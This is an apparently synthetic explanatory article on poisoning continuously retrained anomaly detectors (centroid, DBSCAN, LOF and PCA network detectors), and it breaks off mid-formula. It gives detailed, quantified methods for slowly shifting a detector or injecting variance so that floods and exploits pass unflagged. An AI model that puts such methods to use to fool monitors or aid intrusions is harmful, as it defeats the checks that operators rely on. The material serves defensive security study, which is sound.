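# Poisoning of online and continuously retrained anomaly detectors

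## What is an online anomaly detector, and how can an attacker influence what it learns?

An anomaly detector is a program that models normal data and raises an alarm when a new observation deviates from the model by more than a threshold. Security teams use anomaly detectors to watch networks, web servers, email and industrial equipment. The detector needs only a record of normal activity, so nobody has to describe an attack in advance. Many detectors are online, meaning that they update their models from the data they monitor, either after every observation or at each scheduled retraining. Attackers can send some of that data, and Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) observed in *Antidote* that learning normal behaviour from traffic invites manipulation by attackers. Poisoning means supplying data that a model will learn from, so that it later makes errors the attacker wants.

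Suppose the number of requests a web server receives each minute follows a bell curve with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. The detector's model of normal traffic is a single number, the mean. Each new minute's score is its distance from the mean, and the threshold is 60, or three standard deviations. A minute with 230 requests scores 30 and passes, while one with 400 scores 200 and raises an alarm. Real detectors usually measure many quantities at once, but their arithmetic can be just as simple. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, study a detector that averages its training data into a centre and flags any point further from the centre than a fixed radius.

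A false positive is an alarm on a harmless observation, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless observations that raise one. A false negative is an attack that raises no alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks that go unflagged, which is also the attacker's success rate. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. With a threshold of 60, the example detector gives about four false alarms a day and misses an attack that adds 40 requests a minute in 84% of minutes. With a threshold of 40, it misses the same attack only half the time but gives about 65 false alarms a day. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of detectors under gradual drift, tried thresholds from 2 to 4 standard deviations. In most settings, it required several high scores in a row before an alarm, because single readings set off too many false alarms.

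The trade-off also appears in real systems. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports tests of an email virus detector on six viruses. The anomaly detector alone missed at most 2% of viral messages but flagged 16 to 19% of ordinary mail. Adding a second filter, which compared suspicious messages with the user's earlier mail and with known viruses, cut false positives to 1% or less but raised the share of missed viral messages to between 2 and 4%.

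### The update loop

A model that is never updated becomes less accurate as normal behaviour changes. Network traffic varies with the time of day, as Kloft and Laskov point out, and a computer's behaviour depends on the applications it runs. If legitimate traffic to the example server grows to 280 requests a minute while the model's mean stays at 200, the detector will raise false alarms in most ordinary minutes. Concept drift is a change over time in the data or in what the data means, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model.

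Each minute, the example server's detector counts the requests from the past minute and scores the count against the current mean. If the score exceeds 60, the detector raises an alarm and keeps the count out of the training data. Otherwise, it stores the count, discards the oldest one, and recomputes the mean. The stored counts form the training window, the set of past observations from which the detector computes its current model. With a window of 1,440 counts, or one day, replacing an old count *y* with a new count *x* moves the mean by (*x* − *y*)/1,440. Replacing a minute of 200 requests with an accepted minute of 260 therefore raises the mean by only about 0.04 requests, but a full day of accepted minutes replaces every count in the window and thus the entire model.

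Detectors differ in when they retrain and on what data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a network detector that retrains every week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything it flagged. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes a detector for industrial control systems that retrains periodically on a mix of new data and part of the old training set.

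Retraining only on data that the current model did not flag is called self-filtering. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, built it into the detector they analysed so that an attacker could not feed in arbitrary data. However, the model that filters the data is the same one the attacker is trying to shift, and once it has shifted a little, it accepts data that it would previously have rejected. Huang and colleagues identify this as the weakness of repeated retraining, because it lets an attacker build a weak attack into a strong one over many rounds.

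### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker who wants to get a large number of requests past the example detector can use evasion or poisoning. Evasion disguises the attack and leaves the model unchanged. For example, the attacker could send 40 extra requests a minute for five minutes instead of 200 in one, and most of those minutes would fall under the threshold. Huang and colleagues describe an older case in which researchers rewrote attacks on two Unix programs so that the shortest sequence of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) that could reveal the attack was longer than the detector examined at one time. In poisoning, the attacker changes the model until it scores the undisguised attack as normal.

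Traffic that evades an online detector can also poison it. Anything that stays under the threshold enters the training window, so a disguised attack at 240 requests a minute pulls the mean upwards whether or not the attacker planned it. The poisoned data stays in the window after the attack traffic stops, until it ages out, and in some designs it never does. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that when a system keeps a permanent store of past examples, every later update uses that store, so a single corruption carries forward.

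Bad data can also get into the dataset engineers use to build the first model. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that studies of online poisoning do not fully cover this route, and that training-time corruption of industrial detectors has received much less direct study than evasion.

The standard vocabulary for all this comes from Barreno and colleagues, who sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, later worked the scheme out in detail. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory one leaves training alone and exploits the model as it stands. An integrity attack aims at false negatives. An availability attack aims at so many errors, usually false positives, that the system becomes useless. Attacks also range from targeted, where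 the attacker cares about one particular intrusion, to indiscriminate, where any success will do. For the example server, the first two axes give these combinations:

| | Integrity: missed attacks | Availability: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative: attack on training** | Raise the learned mean until a flood of 400 requests a minute passes | Raise the learned mean until ordinary minutes set off alarms |
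| **Exploratory: attack on use** | Spread the flood thinly over many minutes | Send harmless bursts that keep setting off alarms |

An availability attack can serve an intruder as well, since an administrator who is tired of false alarms may switch the detector off.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the causative integrity attack with a spam filter that counts words and ignores their order. The spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" but first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The filter learns to treat the earlier message as harmless, and so accepts the later one because it contains the same words. The attack fails if the filter does not retrain before the spam campaign starts, and it works less well for words that the filter already strongly associates with spam.

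### What the attacker can do

Most of the research assumes an attacker who can add data but cannot alter or delete what others send. Kloft and Laskov describe this in terms of file permissions, saying the attacker can "append" but not "write". The preprint by Kloft and Laskov (2010) describes a realistic attacker as someone who can read traffic on its way to a machine and send their own, but has no access to the machine itself. As another example, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* notes that defenders often collect malware samples for training from websites and honeypots (decoy systems meant to attract attacks), and that an attacker can supply samples to both.

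Huang and colleagues distinguish two ways an attacker can add data. In the first, which applies to a spam filter, the attacker inserts a limited number of whole observations with any content. In the second, which applies to the example server, each observation is a one-minute count that includes honest users' traffic, so the attacker can only increase the count. Extra traffic sent only to distort what a detector learns is called chaff. Huang and colleagues use the second model for the network detector, which relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the main directions in which data vary. Their attacker cannot delay or discard other people's traffic, and cannot send more than the network links can carry. These limits fit an outsider, but an insider or someone in control of a router along the way could do more.

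The attacker must also stay below the alarm threshold, and not only to avoid being noticed. The detector discards whatever it flags (self-filtering), so flagged chaff never reaches the training window and has no effect on what the detector learns.

It is a modest assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm, and it follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Kloft and Laskov make a much stronger assumption, that the attacker knows the trained model precisely throughout the attack. They argue that anyone who eavesdrops on the same application sees approximately the same harmless data as the detector. But the match is only approximate, and eavesdropping does not reveal the threshold or what an operator removed by hand. An early analysis by Nelson also assumed that the attacker supplies all the training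 data once the attack begins, which Nelson later called unrealistic.

Researchers make such assumptions on purpose. Barreno and colleagues write that the custom in computer security is to overestimate the attacker when in doubt. A limit on what an all-knowing attacker can do also applies to a weaker one with the same access to the data. Strong assumptions are therefore right for proving that a detector is safe, but much less useful for showing that it is in danger, because an attack that works with perfect knowledge may fail for an outsider with a partial view. Nelson warns that analysing an attacker without limits can make the situation look unnecessarily bleak. At least one common assumption also favours the defender, as when Kloft and Laskov start from a model trained on purely harmless data.

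### The boiling-frog attack

A boiling-frog attack spreads poisoning over many updates, keeping each addition small enough that the current model accepts it as normal. Huang and colleagues describe it for a detector that retrains weekly. The attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more each week after that. Each retraining includes the chaff that the previous week's model failed to flag, which shifts the model so that it accepts more chaff the following week. Once the model has shifted far enough, the attacker stops adding chaff and launches the real attack. The name comes from the folk tale that a frog will stay in water until it boils if the water warms slowly enough.

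Suppose the example server retrains every night on that day's accepted counts, and an attacker wants to send 200 requests a minute on top of the normal 200. The attacker adds 20 requests a minute on the first day, 40 on the second, and 20 more each day after that. Retraining raises the mean each night. After eight nights the mean is near 360 and the detector accepts counts up to about 420. The full attack brings the total to around 400 requests a minute, which the detector accepts in more than four minutes out of five.

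By this point the attacker has sent about a million requests of chaff, and alarms have risen from four a day to between 30 and 40. If all the extra traffic stops, minutes with only the 200 legitimate requests fall so far below the new mean that nearly every one raises an alarm. The attacker could add 10 requests a day instead of 20. Alarms would then rise only to nine or ten a day, but the preparation would take sixteen days and about twice as much chaff.

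The outcome of such an attack depends mainly on three things. The first is ν, the fraction of the training data that the attacker supplies. In the eight-day example, ν counted in requests rises from 9% on the first day to 44% on the last, which would be hard for an outsider to achieve on a busy site. Kloft and Laskov consider a cap on ν natural in security applications because an attacker may struggle to outweigh the harmless traffic.

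The length of the training window also affects how much influence each observation has. In a month-long window, each observation has a thirtieth of the weight it would have in a one-day window, but the model then takes a month to catch up fully with legitimate growth.

The last is the rule for accepting data, which covers the threshold, self-filtering and any condition under which learning stops. Kloft and Laskov analyse one such rule, in which the attacker must keep the false positive rate below a limit α, for example because the operator stops learning when false alarms become too frequent. If the operator of the example server stopped learning whenever more than 1% of minutes raised an alarm, the eight-day attack would exceed the limit on its first day, at just over 2%, while the sixteen-day version would stay under it, at about 0.7%.

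## How much traffic does it take to shift a detector that averages past data?

A detector that averages past data is simple enough that researchers can calculate exactly how many points an attacker must send to shift it by a given distance. In some cases, they can prove that no number of points is enough.

In the centroid detector described earlier, each observation is a point with one coordinate for each measured quantity. The detector raises an alarm on a new point *x* when ‖*x* − *c*‖ > *r*, where *c* is the average of the *n* training points and *r* is the radius. The example server's detector is the one-dimensional case, with *c* = 200 requests a minute and *r* = 60. Kloft and Laskov note that security researchers have used the method widely. PAYL, an intrusion detector that models the bytes in network packets, is a special case.

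The centre moves as new data arrive, but the radius stays fixed. Kloft and Laskov defend the fixed radius as ordinary practice, since operators set the threshold by hand after inspecting false alarms. A detector that refitted its radius at each retraining would give the attacker a second quantity to poison.

### The best attack

Let *A* be the attack point, which starts outside the radius. The attacker has to drag the centre towards *A* until *A* is within *r* of it. A new training point *x* with weight *w* in the average moves the centre by *w*(*x* − *c*), and only the part of that movement in the direction of *A* helps the attacker. The detector discards *x* unless it lies within *r* of the centre, so the useful movement is at most *wr*. The attacker achieves this maximum only by placing *x* on the boundary, on the line from *c* to *A*. For the example server, that means sending enough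 chaff to bring each minute's count to 60 above the current mean.

Displacement, written *D*, is the distance the centre has moved towards *A*, measured in radii. If *A* starts 3.3 radii from the centre, as a flood of 400 requests a minute does on the example server, the attack needs a displacement of 2.3.

### Unlimited memory

Some detectors keep every observation they have ever accepted. The first poison point then joins *n* others and has weight 1/(*n* + 1), the next has weight 1/(*n* + 2), and so on. After *i* poison points the displacement is

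*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*).

The curve 1/*t* falls as *t* grows, so each term 1/(*n* + *k*) is smaller than the area under the curve between *n* + *k* − 1 and *n* + *k*. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area between *n* and *n* + *i*, which gives

*D* ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*), or equivalently *i* ≥ *n*(e^*D* − 1).

The number of poison points an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to shift the detector. Nelson and Joseph first proved this in 2006, in *Bounding an attack's complexity for a simple learning model*, and the logarithmic bound is Kloft and Laskov's version. With 1,000 initial training points, shifting the detector by one radius takes about 1,718 poison points, and shifting it by three radii takes about 19,086.

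A detector this hard to shift also loses the ability to adapt to legitimate changes in traffic. Suppose the example server's detector has kept one count a minute for a year, and legitimate traffic then rises permanently from 200 to 280 requests a minute. A month later, the mean has risen by only about six requests a minute, even if the detector accepts every new count. An operator who wants the detector to follow normal behaviour therefore can't weigh last year's traffic as heavily as today's.

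Unlimited memory also gives little protection against attacks that start close to the boundary. For small displacements, ln(1 + *i*/*n*) is almost the same as *i*/*n*, so the number of points needed grows almost linearly with the displacement. A displacement of 0.18 radii takes about 197 points with unlimited memory, compared with about 180 if the attacker gains a full 1/*n* with every point.

### A fixed window

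A detector with a fixed training window has to remove something each time it adds a point. The rule that is easiest to analyse, average-out, removes a copy of the current mean instead of an actual observation. The new centre is *c* + (*x* − *c*)/*n*, so the detector needs to store only the centre. Every poison point on the boundary now adds 1/*n* to the displacement, however many came before it, and after *i* points

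*D* = *i*/*n*.

Shifting the detector by one radius takes 1,000 points when *n* = 1,000, and shifting it by three radii takes 3,000. Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector with this property "cannot be considered secure" against an attacker who controls all the incoming data. With a window ten times as long, the attacker needs ten times as many points, but the detector adapts more slowly.

Removing a random training point gives the same result on average, because the average of a randomly chosen point is the current mean. Removing the oldest point, as a sliding window does, makes the detector somewhat easier to poison, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as essentially equivalent because the attacker knows in advance which point will leave. While harmless points are still leaving, each poison point lands one radius beyond the displaced centre and replaces a point that lay, on average, at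 the original centre. Each replacement therefore moves the centre by (*D* + 1)/*n* radii instead of 1/*n*, and this shift grows as the attack proceeds. Once the window holds only poison, the pace settles at about two radii per window.

| Displacement needed (*n* = 1,000) | Unlimited memory | Remove the average or a random point | Remove the oldest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 197 points | 180 points | 166 points |
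| 1 radius | 1,718 points | 1,000 points | 694 points |
| 3 radii | 19,086 points | 3,000 points | about 1,670 points |

A more promising rule removes the training point nearest to the new one. Poison that gathers on one side of the centre should then mostly replace earlier poison, while harmless points on the other side stay and hold the centre in place. Kloft and Laskov tested this rule on artificial bell-curve data with 100 training points, 500 poison points and between 2 and 100 dimensions. At each step, their simulated attacker found the best position the detector would accept for a poison point to replace each training point that could be removed, then chose the replacement that moved the centre furthest.

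Displacement still grew linearly. In a few dimensions the attack was about as slow as against unlimited memory, but in many dimensions it was faster than against average-out, because points in a high-dimensional space lie far from even their nearest neighbours. If *n* equal balls fill a ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions, each has a radius of about *r*/*n*^(1/*d*). For 1,000 points that is 3% of *r* in two dimensions, 50% in ten and 97% in 250. In many dimensions, a poison point that replaces its nearest neighbour can therefore move that part of the training set by nearly *r*. Web requests are at the high-dimensional end of this range. Kloft and Laskov needed about 250 dimensions to capture 99% of the variation in samples of 1,000 requests.

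Under this rule, a harmless point can end up so far behind the moving centre that no acceptable poison point has it as its nearest neighbour. The point then stays in the window permanently and slows the attack. The simulated attacker avoided this by replacing such points just before they were out of reach, even when replacing a different point would have gained more at that step.

### An attacker who supplies only part of the data

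So far every new point has come from the attacker, which is rarely realistic. Kloft and Laskov next let each new point come from the attacker with probability ν, and otherwise from harmless traffic whose average stays at the original centre. Under average-out, a poison point adds 1/*n* to the displacement. A harmless point pulls the centre back by *D*/*n* on average, so the pull gets stronger the further the centre has moved. The expected change for each new point is

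[ν − (1 − ν)*D*]/*n*.

Displacement stops growing when this reaches zero, at *D* = ν/(1 − ν). Starting from the original centre, the expected displacement after *i* points from both sources is

*D* = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/*n*)^*i*] × ν/(1 − ν).

The part in square brackets climbs from 0 towards 1, so the average displacement approaches the ceiling but never passes it. An attacker who controls 5% of the data can shift the detector by up to 0.053 radii, and one who controls 20% can shift it by up to 0.25. Shifting it by a full radius takes half the data, and shifting it by three radii takes three quarters. This is a much stronger guarantee than the exponential amount of traffic required under unlimited memory, because an attack that needs more than the ceiling fails however long it runs.

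The window length affects how quickly the centre approaches the ceiling, but not the ceiling itself. With ν = 0.05, the displacement reaches 61% of the maximum after one window's worth of traffic and 94% after three. Because the ceiling is an average, the centre can fluctuate beyond it, and the attacker needs only one moment when it does. A longer window makes these fluctuations smaller. With ν = 0.05, Kloft and Laskov's bound on the variance allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling, when *n* = 1,000, and up to about 0.0024 when *n* = 100,000. These are worst cases, and the fluctuations are smaller if harmless traffic varies little in the direction of the attack. In their simulation, with *n* = 100,000 and 500,000 new points, the centre followed the predicted curve closely.

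The ceiling applies only when the attacker inserts separate observations among the harmless ones, as with a detector that scores individual web requests or emails. It does not hold for a detector that scores totals, such as the one on the example server, because the attacker can add chaff to every one-minute count and leave no clean observations to pull the mean back. The eight-day attack described earlier raised that server's mean from 200 to about 360, a displacement of 2.7 radii, although the attacker never sent more than 44% of the requests. If the ceiling applied to shares of requests, 44% would allow a displacement of only 0.79 radii.

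### Suspending updates when false alarms rise

The calculation above assumes that the detector accepts every harmless point, wherever the centre has moved. In practice, as the centre moves towards *A*, harmless points on the far side start to fall outside the radius. The detector raises false alarms on them and, because of self-filtering, leaves them out of the average. These are the points that would pull the centre back the most. If the detector rejects half of the harmless traffic, an attacker who sends 5% of all points supplies 9.5% of the accepted ones. This larger share moves the centre further and causes more rejections.

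The limit α that Kloft and Laskov place on the false positive rate guards against this. When the rate exceeds it, the operator loads a known safe version of the model and temporarily switches off updates. As long as the rate stays below α, rejections can help the attacker in only two ways. The missing points weaken the pull towards the original centre by at most α*D*. And because the missing points lie mostly on the far side, the average of the accepted ones shifts towards *A*, by at most α. With both effects at their maximum, displacement stops growing at

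*D* = [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)].

For ν = 0.05 and α = 0.005, this ceiling is 0.0579 radii, compared with 0.0526 when the detector accepts all harmless data. A low limit on false alarms therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly.

The proof assumes that the operator resets the model as well as freezing it, because freezing alone leaves the centre wherever the attacker has moved it. It also assumes that harmless data are spread symmetrically around the original centre along the direction of the attack, so that resetting the model doesn't give the attacker a head start.

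The false positive rate is harder to measure than the formula suggests, because an operator sees alarms and must find out which are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate before updating the model. They also warn that a very low α would keep updates switched off almost permanently. An attacker could exploit that by causing false alarms, leaving the operator with a model that no longer follows legitimate change.

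### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on web requests recorded over ten days at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They drew 2,950 at random from 145,069 requests with an average length of 489 bytes. The attacks were 69 examples of 20 exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run code the attacker chooses. The exploits came from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems can be broken into. The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and scaled the result so that long and short requests were comparable.

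The calculation gives the ideal poison as a point in a space of three-byte sequences, but the attacker has to send a real string of bytes, and there is no known efficient general way to find the string that fits best. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests. This produced long requests, which an administrator might notice. The attacker could hide the extra content in the body of a type of request that doesn't need a body, since the server would ignore it.

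In the first test, the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector kept a window of 250 requests and, when a new request arrived, removed its nearest neighbour. All 20 exploits eventually passed as normal, after the attacker had replaced between 2% and 35% of the window (5 to 88 requests). The centre moved at about half the speed expected under average-out, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to the approximations in building real requests.

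They then calculated the share of traffic each exploit would need against a detector trained on 1,000 requests. For an exploit *D* radii outside the boundary, the ceiling gives a critical share of *D*/(1 + *D*). The exploits lay 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside, so their critical shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the 20 exploits needed at least 13%, and the other five needed less than 10%.

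These percentages come from the formula. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack for only two exploits, the furthest from the boundary and the nearest. The furthest targeted WebDAV, a file-sharing feature of Microsoft's IIS web server. The formula predicted a critical share of 15.2% of the traffic, and the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The nearest targeted a program called ALT-N WebAdmin. The formula predicted 5.5%, and the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. With the false alarm limit at 0.5%, the guarded ceiling rules out success below about 14.8% for the first exploit and 5.0% for the second, which agrees with both simulations.

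They chose the 0.5% limit based on another experiment, in which they measured the highest false positive rate that poisoning caused at different values of ν. They judged that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. However, they measured the rate on only 500 harmless requests, so a third false alarm would exceed the limit. An operator would need a much larger sample to tell a real rise from chance.

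Kloft and Laskov argue that needing 5% to 20% of the traffic could make an attack extremely expensive on a highly visible site. A quiet site would take far fewer requests. The institute's server received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker could supply 15.2% of the total with about 2,600 a day, or fewer than two a minute. By the formula, an attacker with 16% of the traffic and a window of 1,000 requests would get the WebDAV exploit accepted after sending roughly 550 poison requests over about five hours.

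The critical shares of 5% to 15% are low partly because every exploit in this experiment started within 0.18 radii of the boundary. Scaling all requests to the same length contributes to these small distances, because it limits how far any request can lie from the centre. An attack that starts two radii outside the boundary would need two thirds of the traffic. The 5% to 15% range therefore describes these exploits under this way of measuring requests, and another detector would need its own calculation.

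### When harmless traffic changes

The ceiling depends most on the assumption that harmless traffic keeps a constant mean. That assumption is questionable, since people use online detectors because normal behaviour changes.

If the average of harmless traffic moves δ radii towards the attack point and stays there, harmless points pull the centre towards δ instead of zero, and the ceiling becomes ν/(1 − ν) + δ. With δ = 0.05, the critical share for the WebDAV exploit falls from 15.2% to 11.4%. For the ALT-N exploit, which needs only 0.058 radii, it falls from 5.5% to less than 1%. A change in the opposite direction makes the attack harder by lowering the ceiling by δ, but an attacker can wait for a favourable change. Telling poisoning apart from ordinary concept drift is a separate and harder problem.

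The web experiments could not reveal this weakness because the mean of the harmless traffic was constant by design. Kloft and Laskov sampled requests at random from the ten days, which removed any daily pattern, and in the simulations with the false alarm limit they drew harmless traffic repeatedly from the same 500 requests. The close match between 15.2% and the simulated results is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but little evidence of how well the ceiling would hold on a live server.

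The attacker's share of traffic also varies. An attacker who sends a steady stream amounting to 5% of daytime traffic will supply about 17% at night if legitimate traffic falls to a quarter of its daytime level. At the institute's average rate, a window of 1,000 requests covers less than two hours, so it could contain only night traffic. To rely on the ceiling, an operator would need to calculate it from the largest share the attacker could have over any period as long as the window. A longer window helps because it averages quiet hours with busy ones.

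Other assumptions in the proofs favour the attacker, who knows the exact centre at every step and can create any point in the space. A real attacker has to send valid requests, so a real attack would usually need more poison than the calculated minimum.

### One-class SVMs, DBSCAN and LOF

Bhargava (2019), in *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, studied how much poisoned data an attacker needs to make three other classical detectors accept a chosen attack. The attacker cannot change the attack but can create fake data around it. For example, a thief who wants to make one large purchase with a stolen card gains nothing by making it smaller, but might be able to make large purchases look normal.

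A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around most of its training data. *Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* describes one that monitors a computer's system calls and needs periodic retraining. A close relative fits a ball around the data while allowing a chosen fraction of points to fall outside. Kloft and Laskov note that setting this fraction to 1 gives the centroid detector, in which every point has a weight of 1/*n* in the centre. At lower fractions, points near the edge count for more. With the fraction set to 1% and 1,000 training points, a single point can have up to a tenth of the total weight, 100 times its weight in a simple average. Poisoning an SVM could therefore take far fewer points than the counts for the centroid detector suggest.

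DBSCAN is a clustering method that treats a point as normal if it belongs to a dense group. A point with at least *m* others within a distance ε is a core point, and everything within ε of a core point joins the same cluster. Bhargava's attacker gets an attack accepted by building a chain of core points from the nearest cluster to the attack point. Neighbouring core points can share the poison points around them, so a gap of length *d* takes about *m* × *d*/(2ε) poison points, with *d*/(2ε) rounded up to a whole number. For *m* = 30 and a gap of 4ε, that is 60 points. An attacker who knows the training data needs fewer, because harmless points already in the gap can join the chain. The number of poison points grows in proportion to the distance, as it does for a centroid detector with a fixed window.

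Bhargava tested the attack with *m* = 30 on five datasets, including ones on network intrusions, fraudulent card payments and thyroid disease. The main intrusion set had 700 normal records from KDD Cup '99, a widely used but old collection. On average, the attacker had to supply about 6% of the training data, or 42 points for a set of 700.

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a point with the density around its β nearest neighbours. A point in a much sparser area than its neighbours gets a high score. An attacker can always defeat LOF by placing β points close to the attack, because the attack and its new neighbours then have similar densities. This number doesn't depend on how far the attack lies from normal data or how large the training set is. With β = 20, Bhargava found that an average of 7.6 points, or 1.4% of the training data, was enough.

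These counts are not directly comparable with those for the centroid detector. Bhargava assumes an attacker who can put arbitrary points into the training data, while Kloft and Laskov's attacker has to get each point past the current model. The difference matters most for LOF, since the first poison points placed in an empty area may look anomalous. If the detector filtered its own training data, the attacker might have to add points gradually outwards from the normal data, which would take more of them.

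The results also raise a problem for the guard that suspends updates when false alarms increase, because a detector can appear to improve while an attacker is poisoning it. Poisoning a centroid detector causes false alarms because its boundary moves away from some harmless data, but poisoning DBSCAN extends the accepted region and keeps all of the old one. Across nine kinds of anomaly, Bhargava found that DBSCAN's false positive rate fell in seven cases, in one of them from 1.7% to 0.3%, and stayed the same in two. For LOF it fell in seven cases and rose in only one, from 2.0% to 2.1%.

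## How was the PCA detector for network traffic poisoned?

Some detectors learn how several measurements usually vary together, whereas a centroid detector measures how far an observation lies from an average. An attacker can poison detectors of the first kind by changing the variance of the training data. The best-studied example uses PCA to monitor a backbone network, the high-capacity core that carries an internet provider's traffic between cities. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) introduced this detector, and researchers at UC Berkeley and Intel later worked out how to poison it.

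### How the detector works

Traffic enters and leaves a backbone at sites called points of presence. All the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another forms a flow. A flow usually crosses several links, which it shares with many other flows. Operators routinely count the bytes on every link, but measuring every flow separately requires many more resources. The detector therefore has to use link totals to find a surge in a single flow, such as a denial-of-service flood (traffic sent to overwhelm a target), even though the surge may be barely visible in those totals.

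PCA relies on link volumes rising and falling together. Suppose two links carry much of the same traffic. If one link's volume is plotted against the other's, a normal week's readings form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A reading further along the diagonal means the links are busier, while one well off the diagonal is suspicious, even if neither volume is unusual by itself.

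With *m* links, each reading is a list *y* of *m* volumes. The detector subtracts each link's training average from its volume. If *Y* is the table of all the training readings after this subtraction, the first component is the vector *v* of length 1 that makes ‖*Yv*‖ as large as possible. ‖*Yv*‖² is proportional to the variance of the data in the direction of *v*. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

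Lakhina and colleagues studied two backbones, with 49 and 41 links, and found that three or four components captured most of the variance. They examined the components in order and stopped at the first one along which the week's traffic contained a spike of more than three standard deviations. This left four components in each dataset, which form the normal subspace, the variations that the detector treats as normal.

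If the columns of *P* are the normal components, the detector splits each new reading into two parts:

*y* = *PP*ᵀ*y* + (*I* − *PP*ᵀ)*y*.

The first part is the variation that the normal subspace accounts for, and the second is the residual. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold δ², which it calculates with a formula called the Q-statistic:

δ² = φ₁ [*c*√(2φ₂*h*²)/φ₁ + 1 + φ₂*h*(*h* − 1)/φ₁²]^(1/*h*), where *h* = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²).

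φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the sums of the variances, squared variances and cubed variances along the components outside the normal subspace. The constant *c* sets the intended false positive rate and is 3.09 for a rate of one in a thousand. Everything else in the formula comes from the training data, so an attacker who adds variance to that data can change the threshold as well as the components.

The detector did well in its first tests. In one week of traffic from Sprint's European backbone, it found all nine of the large anomalies that a separate analysis of the flows had identified, with one false alarm in 999 ordinary intervals. On Abilene, a backbone for American universities and research laboratories, it found five of six, with ten false alarms in 1,002.

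Lakhina and colleagues expected operators to recompute the components only occasionally, because earlier work had found them reasonably stable from week to week. The poisoning studies instead assume weekly retraining.

### How extra variance hides a flood

Suppose a detector watches two links whose volumes vary independently, with a variance of 100 on link 1 and 1 on link 2, and keeps one principal component. That component points along link 1, so the residual is the variation on link 2. With *c* = 3.09, the Q-statistic sets the threshold at about 3.3 standard deviations, or 3.3 units, so a flood of 50 units on link 2 raises an alarm.

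Now suppose the attacker sends 35 extra units on link 2 in a random 10% of the training intervals. Chaff of size *a* present a fraction *p* of the time has variance *p*(1 − *p*)*a*², which is 0.1 × 0.9 × 35², or about 110. The variance on link 2 rises to 111, which is more than the 100 on link 1, so the first component switches to link 2. After retraining, the detector treats any change on link 2 as normal, so a flood of 50 or even 500 units there leaves no residual. It monitors link 1 instead, with a threshold of about 33 units.

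This chaff averages only 3.5 units per interval. Sending a steady 3.5 units would use the same amount of traffic but have no effect, because the detector subtracts the average before computing the components. For a given total of chaff, rare large bursts add the most variance.

Chaff can also help the attacker without flipping the component. Bursts of 20 units in 10% of intervals add 36 to link 2's variance, which stays well below link 1's. The variance outside the normal subspace rises from 1 to 37, which raises the threshold from 3.3 units to about 20, so a flood of 15 units goes undetected.

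On a real backbone, a flow crosses several links, and the normal subspace usually rotates only part of the way towards the flow. Nelson measures a flow's exposure by its residual rate, which is how much the residual grows per unit of traffic added to the flow. If *R* is a list with 1 for each link on the flow's route and 0 for every other link, the residual rate is ‖(*I* − *PP*ᵀ)*R*‖. When the rate is zero, a flood along the flow does not change the residual.

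A flood is sure to raise an alarm if its volume exceeds 2δ divided by the residual rate, a condition restated from Lakhina and colleagues. The factor of 2 is needed because ordinary traffic can have a residual as large as δ, which may partly cancel the flood's. The attacker can therefore raise this limit by lowering the residual rate, raising δ, or both, so that a larger flood may escape detection.

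Some flows are exposed even without poisoning. Lakhina and colleagues point out that the normal subspace tends to align with the flows that vary most, which makes anomalies in those flows harder to detect. On clean Abilene data, Nelson found that 99% of flows had a median residual rate above 1. The two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles had consistently low rates, so an attacker could hide a flood there without first poisoning the detector. Poisoning makes it possible to hide floods in other flows too.

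Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) report in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* that keeping more components does not protect the detector, even though the attacker's chaff would then account for only one of many. The two-link example suggests that this is because the chaff can take over a component by adding more variance than the weakest one the detector keeps, which becomes easier with each additional component.

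### Three attackers

The attacker wants to send a flood from one point of presence to another without raising an alarm. Nelson assumes that the attacker controls either customers' machines at the entry point or a router there, and considers three levels of attacker knowledge.

An uninformed attacker knows nothing about current traffic and tosses a coin in each interval to decide whether to send a fixed amount of chaff, θ.

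A locally informed attacker can see the volume *x* on the link where their traffic enters the backbone, perhaps by intercepting the operator's own traffic reports. They use a rule called Add-More-If-Bigger, which sets the amount of chaff to

*a* = (max{0, *x* − α})^θ,

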